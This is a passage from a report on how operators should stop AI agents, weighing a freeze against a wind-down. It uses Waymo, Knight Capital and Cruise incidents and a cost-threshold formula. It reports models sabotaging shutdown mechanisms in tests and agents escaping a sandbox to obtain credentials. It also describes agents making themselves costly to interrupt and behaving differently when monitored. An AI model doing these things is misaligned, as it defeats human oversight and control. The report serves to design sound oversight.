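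City agencies described some of the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Others obstructed firefighters responding to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agencies caution that their records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

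Driverless cars were involved in 42 identified incidents that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

Each car was following a cautious rule that had worked in smaller power cuts, but the rule caused trouble when many cars needed help from the same group of people at once. As an invented example, suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After 55 minutes, 275 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about 14 minutes to reach staff. A fairly small shortage of staff can therefore produce long delays. A company whose agents all pause for approval could have the same problem if one fault affected many of them together.

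Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This lets the cars move without permission more often, whereas Koopman wanted the Cruise taxi to have less freedom to do so. Both changes make sense. The Cruise taxi had just been in a collision that its software misinterpreted, so its next decision was unreliable. Most of Waymo's cars were handling the dark lights correctly, and the delay in confirming their decisions was causing harm.

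At the public hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption, and city officials called its response times unacceptably long. KQED, a local broadcaster, reports that a city supervisor has since asked about another traffic breakdown on 4 July.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software can also leave costly effects behind without moving anything physical. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The details come from the US financial regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

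Knight used a program to split its customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, it installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so certain orders activated the old code on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg again. The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

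Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. But Power Peg was on those servers too, so the servers also began sending unwanted orders. The staff had in effect rolled them back to an earlier state that contained the fault.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. The emails were a clue to the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

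Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want in 80 of those stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, and would have to buy them back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about 7 per cent of their combined size.

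After the orders stopped, Knight still held the positions, and their value could change. A general rise or fall in the market would have done limited damage, because the unwanted purchases and sales were almost equal in size. The greater risk came from individual stocks. In 37 of them, Knight had made more than half of all trades during the incident, and the price had moved by more than 10 per cent. Such prices may move back once the unusual trading ends, which would leave Knight with shares worth less than it had paid. But selling many shares quickly can also push the price down. Closing the positions therefore required judgment about prices and timing.

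Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

Knight could have disconnected the program from the market without understanding Power Peg. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff should have had clear guidance on when to do so. Disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate orders, but probably only a minority of Knight's, since the program accounted for about 1 per cent or more of US share trading and Knight as a whole for about 10 per cent.

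An automatic limit could have taken effect before the staff acted. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. A program that blocked new orders above the limit would have worked without that information.

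The Cruise taxi shows the same difference between halting and what comes after. It braked because something was in its path, without correctly identifying what it was. It could have stopped sooner, but stopping didn't require an accurate account of the accident. Pulling over afterward did require one, because it was safe only if nobody was under the taxi. Knight's attempt to remove the new code likewise depended on knowing which code was at fault.

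People may not use a stop in time even when one is available. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and people walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but they suggest that operators should both install a stop and practise using it.

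### Where the comparison with an agent fails

A driverless car can end a journey only by stopping where it is, pulling over or continuing to a safer place, so its designers can study each option in advance. A general-purpose agent might copy a database one day and negotiate with a supplier the next, so no fixed list of safe states will cover everything it does. A company can list the safe states for a particular task, such as copying a table of orders, but would need another list for payments.

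The danger from a stationary Waymo car is also confined to one place. The car can obstruct a street, but people can see it and move it if necessary, and it can't start another car or leave instructions that run on somebody else's computer. But an agent's helpers and scheduled jobs may be on several companies' systems. Knight's unwanted shares are a closer comparison because Knight still held them after its program stopped, although it at least had records of what it had bought and sold.

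Perez points out that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a capable agent may understand the mechanism meant to stop it and act against it. Much of the evidence for this comes from artificial tests. In one set of experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. A benchmark based on more realistic situations found a resistance rate of about 16 per cent, though even that would be unacceptable in a brake. A safety procedure borrowed from a factory may therefore fail if it assumes that the machine won't resist being stopped.

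In other ways, the comparison makes an agent look more dangerous than it may be. The Cruise taxi caused severe injuries within seconds, and nobody could undo them. If the company's cleanup process wrongly deletes half a copy of the orders table, the company can make another copy from the original. It can also usually spend a few minutes checking before it acts, and the effects of that delay are known.

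We also can't use the three companies' failures to estimate how often each kind of stop goes wrong, because those failures attracted investigations by causing harm or disruption. A car that pulls over safely after a minor collision rarely leads to a public report, and neither does a trading program that somebody disconnects after ten seconds.

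## Choosing between a freeze and a wind-down

There is little data on how often each kind of stop goes wrong, so a company has to choose between them using its own estimates. The simple comparison below, created for this report with invented numbers, shows which estimates matter most.

### A threshold for trusting the agent

The comparison uses four quantities:

- *L* is the loss from leaving the running projects unattended until people take over.
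- *E* is the expected cost of cleanup mistakes.
- *p* is the probability that the stopped agent would misuse whatever it can still influence.
- *M* is the harm it could then do.

A freeze costs *L*. A wind-down avoids that loss but costs *pM* + *E* on average. If the final cleanup costs the same either way, a freeze is safer when *pM* + *E* is greater than *L*. The two options are equally good at this threshold, and a freeze is better above it:

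*p* = (*L* − *E*) / *M*

Based on the overnight losses worked out earlier, the company's *L* is $50,000 under a narrow freeze and $40,000 under a wide one. Suppose the agent's cleanup mistakes would cost $10,000 on average, and the agent could do $2,000,000 of harm with its access to the bank and the database. A restricted process knows less about the projects, so its mistakes might cost $20,000. But the agent could mislead the process only through false records, which limits the harm to $60,000.

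| Who does the wind-down | *E* | *M* | Threshold if *L* = $50,000 | Threshold if *L* = $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | $10,000 | $2,000,000 | 2% | 1.5% |
| A restricted process | $20,000 | $60,000 | 50% | about 33% |

On the same figures, the agent's mistakes cost $10,000 less than those of the restricted process, but the agent could do $1,940,000 more harm, so it is cheaper only if *p* is below about 0.5 per cent. Between about 0.5 and 33 per cent, the restricted process is cheaper than both the agent and a wide freeze. The company therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*, since it would make the same choice at 1 per cent as at 30.

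How quickly staff can take over can matter more than *p*. A wide freeze loses the company $4,000 an hour, so if staff can take over within two and a half hours, *L* is less than $10,000. Even a completely trustworthy agent would then cost more in mistakes than it saved. For the restricted process, the limit is five hours. This assumes the process makes expensive mistakes, and rehearsals might reduce their cost.

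The formula also treats a 2 per cent chance of losing $2,000,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $40,000. A small company that couldn't survive the larger loss should set a lower threshold.

### Where the estimates fail

The probability of misuse depends on why somebody sent the signal. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 10 nights in 10,000. Monitoring software catches 9 of these and raises about 100 false alarms on normal nights. If the operator stops the agent after an alarm, the agent has gone wrong in 9 of about 109 cases, so *p* is about 8 per cent. If the operator stops it for routine maintenance, *p* is still 0.1 per cent. The agent could reasonably clean up after the maintenance stop but not after the alarm.

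A company could use its existing logs to test how its model responds to different reasons for stopping, because the tests designed by Biyani and colleagues also work on recordings of other agents. But a model that intended to misuse its cleanup permissions might agree to stop at once, so these tests could miss it.

*M* may have no reliable upper limit. A company can estimate *M* from the permissions it gave the agent, but the agent may acquire others. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents that had started in a sandbox gained access to credentials for the services that stored OpenAI's secrets and controlled access to its cloud systems. They also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. If *M* is ten times the company's estimate, the 2 per cent threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Limiting *M* is usually easier than estimating it. For instance, the company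 can have the bank cap what the agent can send.

Some harms can't be traded off against benefits. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot express the rule that an AI must never disobey a shutdown command. The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer instead has to give the command strict priority, so that the AI considers its other aims only when choosing among actions that obey the command.

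Operators can first rule out any option with a real risk of hurting someone, then compare the others by cost. If every risk of injury counted, however small, a one-in-a-billion chance of a bruise would outweigh any financial loss, so someone still has to decide which risks are serious enough to rule an option out.

An agent can also raise *L* before the signal by making itself costly to interrupt. If the company's agent had locked four more tables as valuable as the first, they would add $140,000 to the overnight loss. That would bring *L* to $190,000 under a narrow freeze and raise the threshold for the agent's own cleanup from 2 to 9 per cent. An agent with a *p* of 8 per cent would then keep its permissions because it had locked more tables.

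Carey and Everitt find the same weakness in non-obstruction, an earlier test of human control. An agent passes if people do at least as well with it running as they would by shutting it down, even if their values change. The test doesn't require shutdown to be harmless, so an agent can pass by making shutdown worse.

The company should therefore estimate *L* before the agent starts work and treat an unexplained increase as suspicious. Saul (2026), who leads an Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without disrupting their business and what doing nothing would cost.

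### Suspected misbehaviour

If people suspect that an agent has misbehaved, they should freeze it widely and keep it out of the cleanup. If *p* is 8 per cent, the agent's own wind-down would cost the company $170,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for a wide freeze until morning and about $25,000 for the restricted process.

US agencies also recommend stopping first. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions nobody told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, preserving evidence, revoking credentials the agents accessed and rebuilding compromised systems. Pausing similar agents makes sense because they may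 share the fault.

The agencies don't count an action as uninstructed if an attacker directed the agent to take it. That distinction may matter when a company reports an incident, but it shouldn't affect the choice between a freeze and a wind-down, because an agent under an attacker's influence is just as unsuitable for the cleanup as one that acted without instructions.

If staff found an innocent explanation for the six wrong payments, such as a supplier's incorrect price list, the preferred option would change, and the agent could help clean up under the limits discussed earlier. Signs that the agent had altered its records would count against even this restricted process, because it relies on those records. The company should then leave everything frozen until staff can check it.

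### A user who changes their mind

If a user decides against a holiday while an agent is booking it, the user has no new reason to distrust the agent and is there to answer questions. The agent can therefore usually wind down its own work. It should start nothing new, list what it has booked and ask what to cancel.

The user may prefer to change the task instead of ending it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to let people redirect an agent partway through without terminating the whole workflow. Someone using an agent to book a trip could then change the hotel and keep the flights.

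The agent needs to be told what the stop interrupted. Joshi recommends that the harness use different messages for an action that didn't run, one that didn't finish and one that another agent stopped. Without an accurate message, the agent has to guess, and it might try to cancel a hotel booking it never made or overlook one it did make.

If cancelling would lose a large deposit or leave another traveller without a room, the user should approve each cancellation separately. If the user presses stop and leaves, nobody can answer the agent's questions, so it should freeze.

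### Lost contact with the operator

A network failure can cut an agent off from its operator before anyone sends a stop signal, so the operator has to decide in advance what the agent will do. For most agents, the best rule is to start nothing new, bring the current step to a safe stopping point, and freeze if contact doesn't return within a few minutes. A ten-minute wait would cost the company about $670 for the lock and the cluster. A restricted process with its own connection could then release them.

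Operators may also become unable to monitor an agent that is still working. The US agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitoring failures and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Lu advises stopping a test when people can no longer monitor it adequately.

Losing contact should never give an agent more authority. Otherwise, an agent seeking more freedom would have a reason to cut the connection.

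The preferred option changes if the agent runs a service that people urgently need. The agent might then keep running only that service until a trusted replacement takes over. If the network failure also cuts the cleanup process off from the bank's records, the process can't make its checks and should leave the payments alone. An operator with many agents should plan for all of them needing help at once, as Waymo's cars did.

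### Control of physical equipment

An agent that runs machinery needs a controlled stop that ends in a safe state. Engineers should design this stop in advance, and the equipment's own safety system should carry it out. Killing the agent while leaving its motors and valves as they are could be dangerous, for example if a chemical reactor still needs cooling. Where people could get hurt, their safety should take priority over the dollar costs of a freeze or a wind-down.

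Perez points out that physics sets the time a train needs to stop and no rule can shorten it. Rules can still limit speeds and keep trains far enough apart to stop in time. Similarly, an operator can limit how fast an agent may run a machine, so there is always time to stop the machine safely.

Railways have to coordinate stops because halting one train affects others on the network. Likewise, if an agent's machine on a production line stops but the one feeding it doesn't, material will pile up between them.

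An immediate halt is better when movement itself is the danger, or when the system has too little information about its surroundings to move safely. The Cruise taxi should have stayed still for the second reason. If its sensors had reliably shown that the road around and beneath it was clear, pulling over might have been safer.

### Freezing first and cleaning up afterwards

Operators can combine the options by freezing the agent, letting a restricted process handle urgent projects and leaving the rest to people. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. The restricted process can act before people can respond, without restoring the agent's permissions.

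Cleanup should start only once the freeze has taken effect. Under Khan's strict standard, none of the run's actions may take effect after the operator sees that it has stopped. A "cancelled" status doesn't prove that a run meets this standard. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents on cloud servers and other devices, describes 24 test runs of a twelve-stage task. The testers requested cancellation after three stages. In half the runs, the program checked for cancellation before each stage, and in the other half it didn't. The system recorded every task as cancelled, including those that went on to finish all twelve stages.

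If a task were still copying the company's orders table, it might recreate part of the copy after the cleanup process deleted it. The cleanup process should therefore check for new activity as well as the task's status. Some steps still have to come before the freeze, such as disabling any task that would start when the agent stops responding.

The company can also apply the formula to each project separately. Dealing with the locked table saves up to $35,000 overnight, and a mistake would probably cost little because the original table is intact. Releasing the cluster saves only $5,000 and could destroy evidence that the saved logs don't contain. If the company suspects misbehaviour, keeping the cluster until morning may be worth the $5,000.

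The process needs permission for these actions before the emergency. Tallam proposes classifying each of an agent's actions in advance by whether compensation can reverse it fully, partly or not at all. Irreversible actions would need explicit approval. For the others, permission to act would also cover the compensating action if the conditions for the original no longer held. A company that authorised a payment batch would then have authorised cancelling it too, and the process wouldn't have to wake a manager to approve it.

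People take over the remaining work and decide whether to restart the agent. According to National Law Review, the US agencies suggest replaying the incident first to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

This sequence costs more than necessary when the agent is trustworthy. At a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the agent's own wind-down would cost the company $12,000 on average, about $8,000 less than the restricted process. A company that often stops its agents for maintenance might therefore let them do their own wind-down in those cases.

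### Separate stop and abort commands

A company could also offer two commands, "stop" to freeze the agent and "abort" to start a wind-down. A person who is unsure should use "stop", because they can still use "abort" afterwards. Waiting costs the company $4,000 an hour, but an abort may cancel things that nobody can restore. The abort must work without the agent, which may already be frozen.

Separate commands also let the company set different rules about who may use them. Any employee could be allowed to stop an agent, much as anyone can press the stop button on an escalator. Only a verified operator should be able to abort, because of the risk from fake signals. If the system receives both commands, "stop" should take priority, even when a cleanup is under way.

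The difference between a freeze and a wind-down may not be obvious to someone in a hurry. An employee who doesn't know what the agent has started can't judge whether an abort is safe, and might choose "abort" because it sounds stronger. Labels such as "Pause everything" and "Cancel its work" would be clearer.

Developers may have to build both the freeze and wind-down commands themselves. *Airlock* reports that CrewAI, a framework for groups of agents, has no command to stop or cancel work, only limits on time and the number of steps. A2A, a standard for communication between agents, lets an operator cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel all tasks at once.

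*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down and pausing it to isolating it and shutting it down completely. It also assigns responsibility for halting the agent, and for reversing its effects when necessary, to whoever controls the environment where it runs. That could be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both, so they should agree beforehand who will carry out an abort.

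### When nobody gives a reason

Some valid stop signals arrive with no explanation. Suppose half of the company's unexplained stops follow alarms, with a *p* of 8 per cent, and the other half are for maintenance, with a *p* of 0.1 per cent. The average is about 4 per cent, which is too high to leave the cleanup to the agent but low enough to use the restricted process. The default should therefore be a wide freeze, followed by the process's approved actions and an alert to the employee on call.

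Letting an agent continue until somebody finds the reason for an alert is a riskier default. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI let its agents' run continue after the alert on 27 June and took the affected server offline only after it failed a week later. This is one case seen in hindsight, and companies rarely publicise false alarms, but a week is a long time to leave an agent running while its operators are unsure about it.

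The company could ask whoever sends the signal to choose a reason from a short list, and treat a blank answer as suspicion of the agent. It should report any suspicion to the harness and the employee on call, but not to the agent. Lu recommends withholding monitoring findings from agents under test, because an agent that knows people are watching may change its behaviour.

This default works for the company because its payments, table and cluster can wait a few minutes without anyone getting hurt. An agent that controls a reactor or answers emergency calls needs a different default, which its operator should choose and test before the agent starts work.
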